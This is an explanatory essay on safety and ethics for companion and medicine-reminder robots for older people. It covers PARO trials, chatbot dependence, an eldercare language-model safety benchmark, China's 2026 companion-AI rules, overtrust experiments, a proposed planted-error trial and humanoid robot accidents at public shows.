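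Menon and Holthaus propose that the robot should estimate its own credibility and change its behaviour before the user stops listening. For less urgent matters, it could approach more slowly, speak more quietly, show a message on its screen, or come near and wait for her to speak first. If its credibility is still low, it should delay or drop routine interruptions such as greetings, small talk and offers of food and drink, so that she still listens when it warns her that the oven is on.

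To illustrate why this might work, suppose each interruption lowers the chance that she heeds the next warning by 2% for the rest of the day. After 24 interruptions, the chance would be about 62% of its starting value (0.98²⁴). After four, it would be about 92%. The main weakness of this calculation is the assumption that an unwanted joke and a welcome offer of tea have the same effect. A good conversation may make her more likely to listen later, in which case a robot that dropped all small talk would lose credibility too.

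Sorting interruptions into routine and critical ones is also difficult. Menon and Holthaus count offers of a drink as routine, but a month of missed offers in hot weather could be hazardous for a frail woman who rarely feels thirsty. They also point out that even a real alarm reduces the robot's credibility, because the robot has to be loud and may interrupt at a bad time.

### Warmth without dependence

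Holthaus and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might heed a polite robot. They may like it and want to go along with it, or they may trust its judgement over their own. Either would be useful when the robot warns someone that the oven is on. But a user who likes the robot enough to go along with it may also prefer its company to a neighbour's, and one who trusts its judgement over their own is at risk of overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants.

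Designers might accept some of that risk if warm robots did people a great deal of good. PARO, a robotic seal, is the most thoroughly tested example. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a cluster-randomised trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The trial assigned whole homes to a treatment instead of individual residents, so that people in different groups didn't share a lounge.

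Residents in nine homes had PARO to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten other homes, residents had the same sessions with a plush toy, a PARO with its robotic features disabled. The last nine homes continued their usual care. Comparing PARO with the plush toy separates the effect of the robotics from the effect of having something soft to hold.

After ten weeks, residents looked at the working PARO more than at the switched-off one (a medium difference of 0.61 standard deviations) and talked to it more (a small difference of 0.29). But the working PARO did not significantly outperform the switched-off one on mood or agitation. Compared with usual care, it increased the pleasure seen on video by 0.20 standard deviations and reduced agitation by 0.12. A staff questionnaire on agitation showed no difference between the three groups, although many staff did not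 complete it.

PARO's novelty also wore off. In the first week, residents' pleasure scores rose during sessions by an average of 6.2 points from the level just before. By the tenth week, they rose by only 2.7 points. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the trial showed little sign of a lasting benefit.

Residents in the PARO group showed more anger than those under usual care in weeks one and five. The anger came from a small number of residents, and the videos suggested several causes: PARO had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or a researcher had taken it away at the end of a session. Session limits meant to prevent attachment can therefore upset someone who is already attached.

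Other research is more favourable. The 2023 review found seven studies in which PARO significantly improved some aspect of well-being, including two that found less loneliness. Moyle and colleagues note that in earlier trials a person had always helped residents engage with the seal, so some of the benefit may have come from that person. Their own trial deserves more weight because it was larger and had a better comparison. They conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that PARO should not replace staff time.

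None of this settles whether a talking companion would help the 82-year-old woman who lives alone and can hold a conversation. The best-known recent trial of talking companions, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), used chatbots without a body. Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to spend four weeks using a chatbot that replied in text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. In all three groups, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end.

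The study randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Few designers would want to rely on that explanation, though, and a company that earns more when people talk longer has particular reason to doubt its own judgement on this question.

The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), by two Cardiff University researchers, describes a pilot under way in south-west England called Comfort Companions. Older people who live alone talk with AI personas in an app, which volunteers from the charity Age UK help them learn to use. The personas are for people waiting for a human befriender and aren't meant to replace one. The researchers argue that companion technology should help people keep up their existing relationships, for example by encouraging them to meet a friend.

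The woman's robot could apply that test to itself. If she rang her daughter five times a week before it arrived and rings twice a week now, its maker should treat the drop as a sign of harm, even if she says she loves the robot. The robot would need her permission to count the calls, and it couldn't tell whether her daughter had started visiting more often.

### Is a friendly robot a deception?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to robot pets in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He argued that owners benefit from such a pet only if they delude themselves about what it is. A dog's affection matters to its owner because the dog feels it. Someone who takes comfort in a robot's affection is wrong about something important in their own life, and Sparrow held that people have a weak duty to see the world as it is. He concluded that it would be wrong to build robots that work by encouraging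 this mistake.

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argue more from consequences. In *Granny and the robots* (2012), they listed deception, infantilisation and the loss of human contact, privacy and control among the ethical risks of robot care for older people. They accepted that a robot pet might still do some people good. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), they argued that deception doesn't require an intention to deceive. If a robot's appearance leads a woman to think it cares about her, her belief is false whatever the designers intended. She may act on that belief, perhaps by confiding in the robot instead of her doctor.

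John Danaher, another philosopher, defends some of what these critics condemn. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), he distinguishes several things that people call robotic deception. He agrees that a robot deceives when it misstates a fact about the world, for example by telling the woman that her daughter rang when she didn't. He doesn't think a robot deceives by acting as if it had a feeling, provided its behaviour is consistent, because people also have only behaviour to go on when they judge one another's feelings. He worries most about a robot that hides an ability, such as one that turns its head away while a concealed camera keeps recording, which he regards as a betrayal.

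Other defenders doubt that users are fooled. Mark Coeckelbergh has compared such machines to stage magic, in which the audience knows about the trick and helps to make it work. Many PARO owners presumably also know that the seal is a machine and play along when they talk to it.

Danaher's argument doesn't account for a company's ability to change how a commercial robot behaves. The woman's robot might greet her warmly every morning for three years, which would pass his test of consistency. But its warmth could change or stop overnight if the company replaced the language model or her subscription lapsed. Nobody she knows would stop caring about her because of a missed payment. Coeckelbergh's comparison depends on the audience knowing about the trick, and a person with advanced dementia may not know.

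Sparrow's objection is weaker than it looks for people who knowingly enjoy the pretence, as adults enjoy a novel. It is strongest where a robot says it has feelings. Designers can avoid such claims with almost no loss. A robot that greets its user with "Good morning, did you sleep well?" is friendly enough without adding that it missed them.

### Scripts and language models

If a robot speaks only from a script of 500 lines, a pharmacist can read all of them in a day and strike out the bad ones. The robot will then never tell a widow that it missed her, because that line isn't in the script. A language model composes each reply based on its training and the conversation so far. Its character usually comes from a written prompt, which can't rule any reply out. If the widow has spent an evening calling the robot by her late husband's name, the model becomes more likely to answer in his manner.

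Makers of talking toys have already found that such characters can stray far from their intended limits. Bans on topics are also hard to enforce because an answer that is harmless for one person can be dangerous for another. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. A younger adult might manage, but an older one with poor balance could fall off the ladder. A filter that looks for violent or hateful words would not block the answer.

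Fan and colleagues sorted such risks into 50 types, drawing on earlier studies, 25 incident reports and 1,000 posts from an online eldercare forum. The types include unsafe advice about medicines, pressure over a will and unhealthy reliance on AI companionship. The team then gave 500 risky prompts to ten language models. A reply counted as safe only if it mentioned the age-related risk and avoided helping with the dangerous act, for example by suggesting a safer alternative.

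The models gave safe replies to between 22.6% and 89.8% of the prompts. Fan and colleagues also asked each model simply to classify the prompts as safe or unsafe. In a further test, they had a separate model look for risks in each prompt and add advice for the main model before it replied. Five of the ten models show the range:

| Model | Prompts it recognised as risky | Safe replies | Safe replies with added advice |
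|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 89.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.8% | 56.2% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 45.0% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 39.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.4% | 22.6% | 72.0% |

Gemini recognised nearly all the risks when asked about them but replied safely less than half the time. This is mildly encouraging for designers, because a model that can recognise a danger may need only a prompt to take it into account. The added advice helped every model.

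If the woman asks one risky question a week, then at the rates in the table, a robot using GPT-4.1 mini would mishandle about 40 of them in a year, and one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 about five. The added advice would cut those numbers to about 15 and three.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The definition of a safe reply is also strict. GPT-5.1 failed on 43.8% of the prompts, but it failed both requirements on only 13.6%. Many of the other failures may have been sensible answers that didn't mention age. A robot that mentioned the woman's frailty every time she asked about a light bulb would soon annoy her, and by Menon and Holthaus's reasoning she would then be less attentive to its alarms.

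The test's larger limitation is that each prompt was a single message, and most were written by a language model and then filtered. Dependence develops over months of conversation, so a maker could score 100% on this benchmark and still have no evidence about whether users become dependent.

The robot may also miss signs of distress that a visitor would notice. The Cardiff researchers cite a review which found that systems for reading emotions from faces perform worst on older faces, with anger and neutral expressions among the least reliably recognized. A handover to the woman's daughter should therefore depend on what the woman says and does, such as not getting up all day, rather than on whether a camera classifies her as sad.

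### China's rules for emotional companions

Some of these limits are now law in China, where rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers may not pander to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, damage their real relationships or manipulate them into decisions against their own interests.

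Providers must also make clear that the user is talking to an AI. They must offer an easy way to leave, such as a voice command, and may not keep the conversation going after the user asks to stop. If they detect a threat to someone's life, they must step in and notify that person's guardian or emergency contact. This requirement is close to the handover in the woman's robot and gives the maker a legal reason to ask for her daughter's number on the first day.

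Lawyers disagree about which users the session limits cover. Latham & Watkins describe a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but only for users who show signs of dependence. According to an analysis in Just Security, the reminder applies to everyone. A cautious maker would remind everyone, since that satisfies both readings. Even then, a user could talk to the robot for 90 minutes at a time, six times a day, without getting a reminder.

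The rules protect children more strictly than elderly people. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. For elderly users, Latham & Watkins lists guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. A widow might be at least as vulnerable as a teenager to a machine that speaks like her husband, but she is an adult who can decide what comforts her. The looser rules for elderly users are defensible as long as she understands what she is talking to.

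The rules may not cover the woman's robot. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the draft's effect would depend heavily on whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version leaves out customer service, question-answering and work assistants, so it would probably exempt a robot that only gave her reminders but cover one that also chatted with her every evening. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, treat the rules as one layer of a framework that also includes China's 2026 system of standards for humanoids. On that view, the maker of a talking robot has to limit both its conversation and its body.

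The rules came just before a product launch that will test them on a large scale. On 30 June 2026 the Chinese company UBTech unveiled the U1, a line of full-size, lifelike humanoids for emotional companionship. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports more than 13,361 advance orders, at prices from 119,800 yuan (about $17,600). UBTech says the robot's language model recognises over 20 emotions with more than 90% accuracy, but this claim needs testing, particularly on older people's faces.

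Days later, two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative calling for clear ethical boundaries for such robots. Li Qingdu, CEO of the rival robot maker DroidUp, also warned of the ethical risks of emotional companionship for adults (Hu, 2026, *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots*).

The fines under the new rules are unlikely to worry a company with advance orders worth at least 1.6 billion yuan. The maximum, for a violation that endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, is 200,000 yuan, less than the price of two of the cheapest U1 robots. In serious cases, the authorities can also order the company to stop providing the service, which would damage the business far more.

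UBTech has stated that its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners", but a lonely owner can ignore a marketing statement. To enforce this limit, the company would have to build a character that declines to play a partner, then check that it still declines after six months of conversation with someone who keeps asking.

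## Testing how far people trust the robot

Many of the limits in the woman's robot work only if she presses the stop button, gets up and turns off the oven, or tells the robot that she has already had today's tablet. If it announces the wrong dose, she is the only person in the flat who can object. A designer who writes "user notices the error" next to a hazard is making a claim about her behaviour that an experiment can test.

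Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Trust that exceeds the robot's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is undertrust. A woman who takes whatever medicine the robot tells her to take overtrusts it. If she ignores a correct reminder because last month's was wrong, she undertrusts it and may miss a dose she needs.

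Holbrook, Holman and colleagues point out in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* that people can overtrust a robot by underestimating either how likely its advice is to be faulty or how much harm the advice could do. The woman might know that her robot sometimes makes mistakes and still take an extra blood thinner because she thinks one more won't harm her.

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, which are cheap and easy to repeat. They can also watch what people do. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note in *More Than Trust* that researchers often treat compliance, meaning that someone does what the robot asks, as a sign of trust. The two measures can give different results. Behaviour is what matters for safety, because a woman who reports little trust in a robot may still take the wrong tablet when it tells her to.

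### Following a robot that has just failed

At the University of Hertfordshire's robot house, 40 people met a home companion robot that either worked properly or was noticeably defective. The robot then made some odd requests. According to the university's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, these included throwing away a pile of unopened letters, pouring orange juice into a plant pot and logging into a password-protected laptop.

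*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports that people rated the faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but that its faults made little difference to whether they did what it asked. Twenty-seven of the 40 poured the juice. The university's announcement gives a higher figure, saying that 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions, but this probably averages over several requests, some of them easier to grant. Whether an action could be undone also had a significant effect on people's willingness to do it, which is relevant to medicine because swallowing a tablet is irreversible.

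Ratings don't always fall after a fault, either. Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (*Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, 2017) borrowed from the Hertfordshire design for a factory task in which people built a toy racing car with a two-armed robot. In some sessions, the robot skipped a part or gave wrong instructions. These faults had no significant effect on how trustworthy, or even how competent, people thought the robot was.

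Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire to test people's trust in a robot. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer sat reading behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in by.

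*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it guide badly minutes earlier. The team then tested worse failures on more volunteers. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, and others saw it point to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that, of 42 participants in total, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. If those 42 include the 26 from the main experiment, 11 of the other 16 followed the robot despite its more blatant fault.

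Later experiments also found that people readily follow robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered study, repeated an earlier physical evacuation in virtual reality and found closely matching exit choices. However, following a robot to a usable exit is not necessarily overtrust, so these results are better evidence that people follow robots in general than that they follow robots that guide them badly.

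### Who were they obeying?

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several innocent explanations that Robinette's team itself offered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger. They may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought the experiment required it. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

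The lack of real danger probably doesn't fully explain why people followed the robot. If it did, people facing a simulated emergency on a screen, who are in even less danger, should be at least as willing to follow a bad robot. But *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports that in the same researchers' earlier experiments, a single mistake could greatly reduce people's trust in a robot. The institute also says that participants in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Smoke and time pressure seem to have made people more obedient. The woman's robot will rarely remind her to take her tablets under those conditions, so the rate of 26 out of 26 is a poor estimate of how often she would follow a wrong reminder at home.

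The experimenter's influence is harder to rule out. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, argue that people who have already agreed to take part in a study find it easier to agree to further requests. They cite an old experiment in which housewives who had answered a short telephone survey were twice as likely to agree, three days later, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify their household products.

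Washburn and colleagues ran their own test in a university library, where students followed a robot and delivered packages. At the end of one route, the robot stopped at an emergency exit, beeped and waited for a minute. Nobody opened the door. The researchers count this as a case where people did not overtrust a robot, but the students didn't know what they were meant to do. One put the package on the floor, reasoning that a delivery driver wouldn't open someone's door. Students might have responded differently to a clear spoken request.

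Washburn and colleagues describe a dormitory experiment that offers a better reply. A robot approached students at the entrance and tried to get in with them. Most lone students refused, while groups of friends let it in more often. When the robot carried a box of cookies, lone students were as likely as groups to let it in, and many of those who did so recognised afterwards that it was a security risk. So people sometimes comply without an experimenter's instructions, but far less uniformly than in the laboratory.

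Holbrook and colleagues designed a virtual-reality experiment to address this problem. Participants first spend a few minutes in a peaceful building, where the robot tells them that they may wander off, use any object and leave by any exit. In the next building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. An attacker then starts shooting, and the robot tries to lead participants towards the danger. In a comparison condition, the robot switches itself off when the emergency begins, which shows what people do without its advice. The paper describes the design but doesn't report how often people followed the robot.

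Authority somewhat like the experimenter's would also influence the woman at home. If her doctor recommended the robot and her daughter set it up, she may well assume that they vouch for what it tells her. A test that completely removed this influence would underestimate how often she obeys the robot.

Even a user who wants to check may not look in the right place. Only a third of Robinette's participants noticed that they could also leave through the doorway they had entered. In the library, half of the students at one stop noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view, but none reported noticing it when the robot was more engaging. A robot that chats pleasantly while the woman opens her pill box could also distract her from the label.

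### Older users

*Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024) included people closer to the woman's age. It compared ten adults at a university, median age 26, with nine residents of an independent living facility, median age 83. A small robot called Obi fed both groups with a spoon. An earlier model of Hello Robot's Stretch also wiped shaving cream off the younger group's legs, to imitate a bed bath. The older group did only the feeding because the team couldn't move the hospital bed and overhead camera to the facility.

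The first three attempts at each task went well, and the researchers planted three errors in the next six. The worst feeding error made the spoon catch on the bowl and fling food at the person. In the worst bathing error, the arm pressed down on the person's leg until the experimenters stopped it.

The younger group's trust in the feeding robot fell after the first errors and stayed low. Their trust in the bathing robot also fell but then recovered, even though the robot kept making mistakes. The older group's ratings didn't change significantly at any point. When the researchers asked whether the feeding robot had performed as expected, eight of nine younger people mentioned an error (the tenth recording was unusable), but only four of nine older people did.

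That last result is alarming for any design that relies on older users noticing mistakes, but it comes from 18 people. The older participants may have noticed the mistake and been too polite to mention it. Half of the younger group had worked with robots before and none of the older group had, so the difference could be due to experience rather than age. A direct comparison found no significant difference in how far the two groups' trust fell. The participants also couldn't correct the robot, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have pressed a stop button.

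The interviews suggest why errors might matter less to older users. When participants discussed whether they would use or buy the feeding robot, 83% of the older group's statements were about something other than its performance, compared with 52% of the younger group's. Older participants talked, for example, about whether a proud friend would accept the robot or whether a human caregiver would be more personal. These concerns are sensible, but a user who judges a robot mainly by them has less reason to keep track of its mistakes.

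### When the robot contradicts her memory

None of these experiments involved medicine. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the woman's situation. The researchers showed 176 people online (average age 41) a video of a robot with a talking head that manages a family's health. The robot tells the user that it is 4 p.m. and time for her medicine, but she remembers that the right time is 5 p.m. The viewers imagined they were the user and said what they would do.

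Of the 176 viewers, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the user's, and ten chose neither. Some had seen a robot that explained where its information came from, including system records that mentioned an iPad on the family's shared account, while others had seen one that just repeated the time. The explanation made viewers less likely to blame the user's memory (about 22% did, compared with half of those without it) and more likely to suspect that someone had altered the schedule. Among viewers who picked one of the two times, 63% followed the robot with the explanation and 73% without it, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

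Going with the robot can be reasonable, though Wang and colleagues read the overall preference as a tendency to overtrust. Suppose the robot is wrong about the time in 1% of cases and the woman in 10%, and their errors are unrelated. The robot is then right and she is wrong in 0.10 × 0.99 = 9.9% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9%. Leaving aside cases where both are wrong, the robot is right about 92% of the time when they disagree, so she would be making a mistake if she always trusted her own memory.

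The calculation changes if she has reason to think someone has tampered with the schedule. If that raises the robot's chance of error to 20%, the robot is right in only about 31% of disagreements. The more worrying viewers are therefore those who suspected a problem and followed the robot anyway. They include 16 of the 35 who blamed the robot itself and 12 of the 35 who thought someone had changed its information. Even these viewers may have thought an hour's difference would do no harm, and they were only watching a video, so they did not have to swallow anything themselves.

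### Robots that admit their mistakes

A robot can help its user by admitting when something goes wrong. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people aged 18 to 39 each solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed in three of them. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or moved on without picking up the piece. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each failure once. After a failure, the robot carried on without mentioning it, said vaguely that something might have gone wrong, or named the mistake and apologised.

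Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. Trust did not differ significantly between people who then saw the same failure again and those who saw different ones, although the second group thought the robot less intelligent after the second failure. People trusted the robot more when it admitted a failed grasp or a misplaced piece than when it said nothing, and a vague admission worked about as well as an exact one. An admission made no significant difference when the robot froze, which people could see for themselves.

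Apologies had a similar effect in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), a study of 30 people. After a four-legged robot failed at two tasks modelled on construction work, a sad face and an apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in one task and 38% in the other.

Designers tend to treat recovered trust as a success, even though an apology doesn't make the robot more reliable. An apology helps most when it identifies the mistake the user needs to correct. If a robot always reports the mistakes it detects, its user may also learn to assume that nothing is wrong when it is silent. The woman's robot can detect that it has dropped a pill box, but she has to catch the errors it can't detect, such as a schedule that nobody updated after her doctor stopped the tablets on Tuesday.

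Most of these experiments also lasted a single session, while the woman would live with her robot for years. The few longer studies suggest that time may not make her more careful. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one in which people's trust in a small humanoid rose over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. *A matter of consequences* combined a storyboard study of 154 people with three weeks of repeated meetings between a physical robot and six people. Errors damaged trust most when they were severe or came early. If a robot works well in its first month, people might therefore keep trusting it despite many errors in its second year, but six people are too few to establish that.

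### Planting errors on purpose

These studies used different robots, tasks and people, so the maker of the medicine robot can't use them to determine how often its own users will catch the robot's errors. The maker has to measure that itself, most directly by planting errors and counting how many of them users catch.

A trial could run for 50 days in people's own homes, with four reminders a day. Ten of each person's 200 reminders (5%) would be wrong. A higher error rate would shorten the trial, but people who find every other reminder wrong will soon start checking all of them. Even 5% is several times the rate the maker would hope for in real use, so people may catch a larger share of the errors in the trial than they would in real use.

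The tablets have to be harmless dummies in a separate pill box, and someone else has to look after the real medicine. Participants would know that the robot may make mistakes, but not when or what kind. Tabatabaei and colleagues told their participants roughly the same thing. The user has to be able to catch each planted error, for example by comparing the reminder with a printed schedule on the fridge. The robot might name the wrong compartment, give a reminder three hours early, or repeat one after the user has said "yes".

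The maker should record what the person does, using a pill box that logs each opening, and sort her response to each planted error into one of three outcomes. If she corrects the robot or refuses, that counts as a catch. If she takes the dummy tablet, that counts as wrong compliance. If she ignores the reminder, it does no harm this time, but the maker can't tell whether she noticed the error.

The test should also count how often people reject correct reminders. If a user rejects 30% of both the wrong reminders and the correct ones, she isn't telling them apart, so her rejections aren't a sign of vigilance, and she misses nearly a third of her doses.

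Comparing the first five errors with the last five would show whether people become less careful as they get used to the robot, and a second round some months later would show this more clearly. The trial also has to include people with memory loss, provided that they agree and that whoever can legally consent for them does too. They are among the most likely customers for a reminder robot, and testing only people with good memories would make the design look better than it is. No researcher should be in the room, since a participant might reasonably expect a researcher to step in.

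### What 120 catches out of 400 would mean

Suppose 40 people complete the trial, each with ten planted errors, and catch 120 of the 400. The catch rate is 30%.

At 99% accuracy, the woman's robot makes about 15 mistakes a year. A designer who assumes that users will catch 90% of them would expect about 1.5 to get through. If users catch only 30%, about 10.5 get through, seven times as many. To get back to 1.5 at that catch rate, the robot would have to make only about two mistakes a year, or one in roughly 700 reminders instead of one in 100. Users who catch 30% of errors help somewhat, but designers should not rely on them as a main safeguard.

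The 30% is also less certain than 400 trials suggest. Ten results from one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because someone who checks the fridge schedule on Monday will probably check it on Thursday, and someone who can't read it will miss every error that depends on it. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. Here m is 10:

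| How alike one person's results are | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate 95% range for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 400 | 26% to 34% |
| Moderately alike (ρ = 0.3) | 108 | 21% to 39% |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 40 | 16% to 44% |

If each person responded the same way to all ten errors, 12 people caught every error and 28 caught none. The average is still 30%, but nobody in the trial caught 30% of the errors. The average would also mislead a designer about how many people catch a repeated error. Suppose an error in the schedule makes the robot give the same false reminder every day for a week. If everyone had an independent 30% chance of catching it each day, 92% would catch it by the end of the week (1 − 0.7⁷). If 12 people always notice and 28 never do, only 30% would catch it.

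The maker should therefore publish how many errors each participant caught as well as the average, and report the results for people with memory loss separately. Twenty people with memory loss might catch 20 errors between them, or 10%, while the other twenty catch 100, or 50%. Of the 15 mistakes a year, about 13 or 14 would then get past someone in the first group. Recruiting more people with good memories would raise the overall average but would not make people with memory loss any safer.

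With results like these, the maker would do better not to rely on the user to check the robot. A pharmacist could confirm every change to the schedule, and a dispenser could lock every compartment except the current one, so that a user who follows a repeated reminder finds that compartment empty. The robot could also explain where its information came from, but Wang's viewers changed their beliefs more clearly than their choices after such an explanation. The maker would therefore have to run the trial again before claiming that the explanation made anyone safer.

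## Accidents and failures in use

A trial with planted errors covers only the errors its designers thought of and the people who agreed to take part. Accidents in public places provide some of the missing evidence. Many recent ones happened at robot shows in China, where humanoids dance and perform martial arts in front of families. These humanoids are very different from a wheeled robot that reminds people to take their medicine, but the accidents show how safety limits can fail when a robot is used away from the people who built it.

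### Two kicks

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot performing martial arts in the botanical garden of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. Kowal (2026) reports in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* that the robot was running a pre-programmed routine and that, according to the organisers, the boy was not seriously injured. His parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

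The robot was probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to Futurism, it weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kg), about as much as the 82-year-old woman's robot. Its low weight did little to protect the boy, because a leg in a spinning kick moves much faster than 0.5 m/s.

Only distance protected the audience at the show. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026), a magazine report on several such accidents, says that there was no solid barrier and that many children were watching from close by.

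According to the subheadline of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), engineers said that the robot worked "as intended". The article doesn't quote any engineer, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* states that nobody established the exact cause. Even if the remark were genuine, it wouldn't be reassuring, because a robot that plays back a fixed sequence of movements can perform every one of them correctly and still kick whoever is standing in the way.

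A more serious accident had already happened in Xiangyang, in Hubei province, on 12 November 2025. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (2026) reconstructs it, partly from the mother's description of security footage. A kindergarten class stood around a humanoid robot in the city's science museum. Under an operator's control, the robot approached, took two more steps and swung its leg round, hitting a five-year-old girl who hadn't moved on the upper lip. She lost four milk teeth, two of them later because of damage to her gums, and has had five laser treatments for the scar.

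The museum said the robot was still in training and rehearsal and that the operator, who worked for a contractor, had misjudged the safe distance. The girl's mother said there had been no barrier, no warning line and nobody assigned to keep the children back. By these accounts, the only safeguard was the operator's estimate of how far the robot's leg would reach.

The contractor settled with the family in August 2026. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reports that the museum promised a full review of its safety risks but kept the shows running. A staff member said that the Unitree robot now generally dances and makes simple gestures, but did not say that the accident was the reason. If the museum has dropped the kicks for good, that is the best kind of change, because safety then doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of distance.

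### Tape, a preset path and a fence

In March 2026, four humanoid robots performed on a stage behind safety tape at a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong, while staff repeatedly told people to stay back. Some children climbed over the tape to touch the robots, and a robot in the middle of a martial arts sequence hit a boy with its leg. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), quotes the rental company as saying that the robot can't promptly stop a movement once it has received the command.

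That is a design fault as well as a crowd problem. Tape and warnings are in the weakest class of measure under ISO 12100, and curious children often ignore them. The backup should have been an operator who could stop the robot. But a kick is hard to interrupt safely, because a robot standing on one leg may fall if it stops halfway. The designer would have to give it a safe way to put its foot down from every point in the movement, or leave the kick out.

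In other accidents, robots walked towards the audience. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path in a Chengdu shopping centre, walked towards the crowd and knocked down an elderly person, who was bruised. According to 中国新闻周刊, there was no physical barrier there either. Later that year, a dancing robot at a shopping centre in Hunan walked towards the audience without warning and toppled forwards. It cut and scarred the nose of a woman named He, who was shielding her four-year-old daughter. She told 北京日报 that there was no solid barrier and that no safety officer intervened in time.

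In Beijing, a fence contained a four-legged robot when a customer who didn't know the handset's buttons made it leap forward. Children pressed against the fence jumped back in fright, but nobody was hurt. Reporters from the newspaper that covered the incident visited several shopping centres and tourist sites and found that some had fixed fences, some had only tape and a few had just staff telling people to keep their distance.

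An amusement park manager, given the pseudonym Huang Nan by 中国新闻周刊, said the industry has no answer to how far away the audience should stand. Suppose a humanoid 1.6 metres tall walks off course at 1 m/s, and the operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice and stop it. The robot covers 1.5 metres before it stops. If it then falls forwards, it reaches about another 1.6 metres, so a rough minimum distance for the front row is 3.1 metres. If the robot has to finish a movement that lasts another two seconds, the minimum grows to 5.1 metres. In a crowded shopping centre, only a barrier is likely to keep children that far back.

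### A security robot and a teddy bear

In July 2016, in an early case that attracted wide attention, a 16-month-old boy and a Knightscope K5 security robot collided in the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The robot was egg-shaped, moved on wheels and weighed about 136 kg. The boy's parents said that it knocked him down and ran over his foot. Knightscope apologised, but said that the robot had swerved to avoid him and had stopped after he ran backwards into it.

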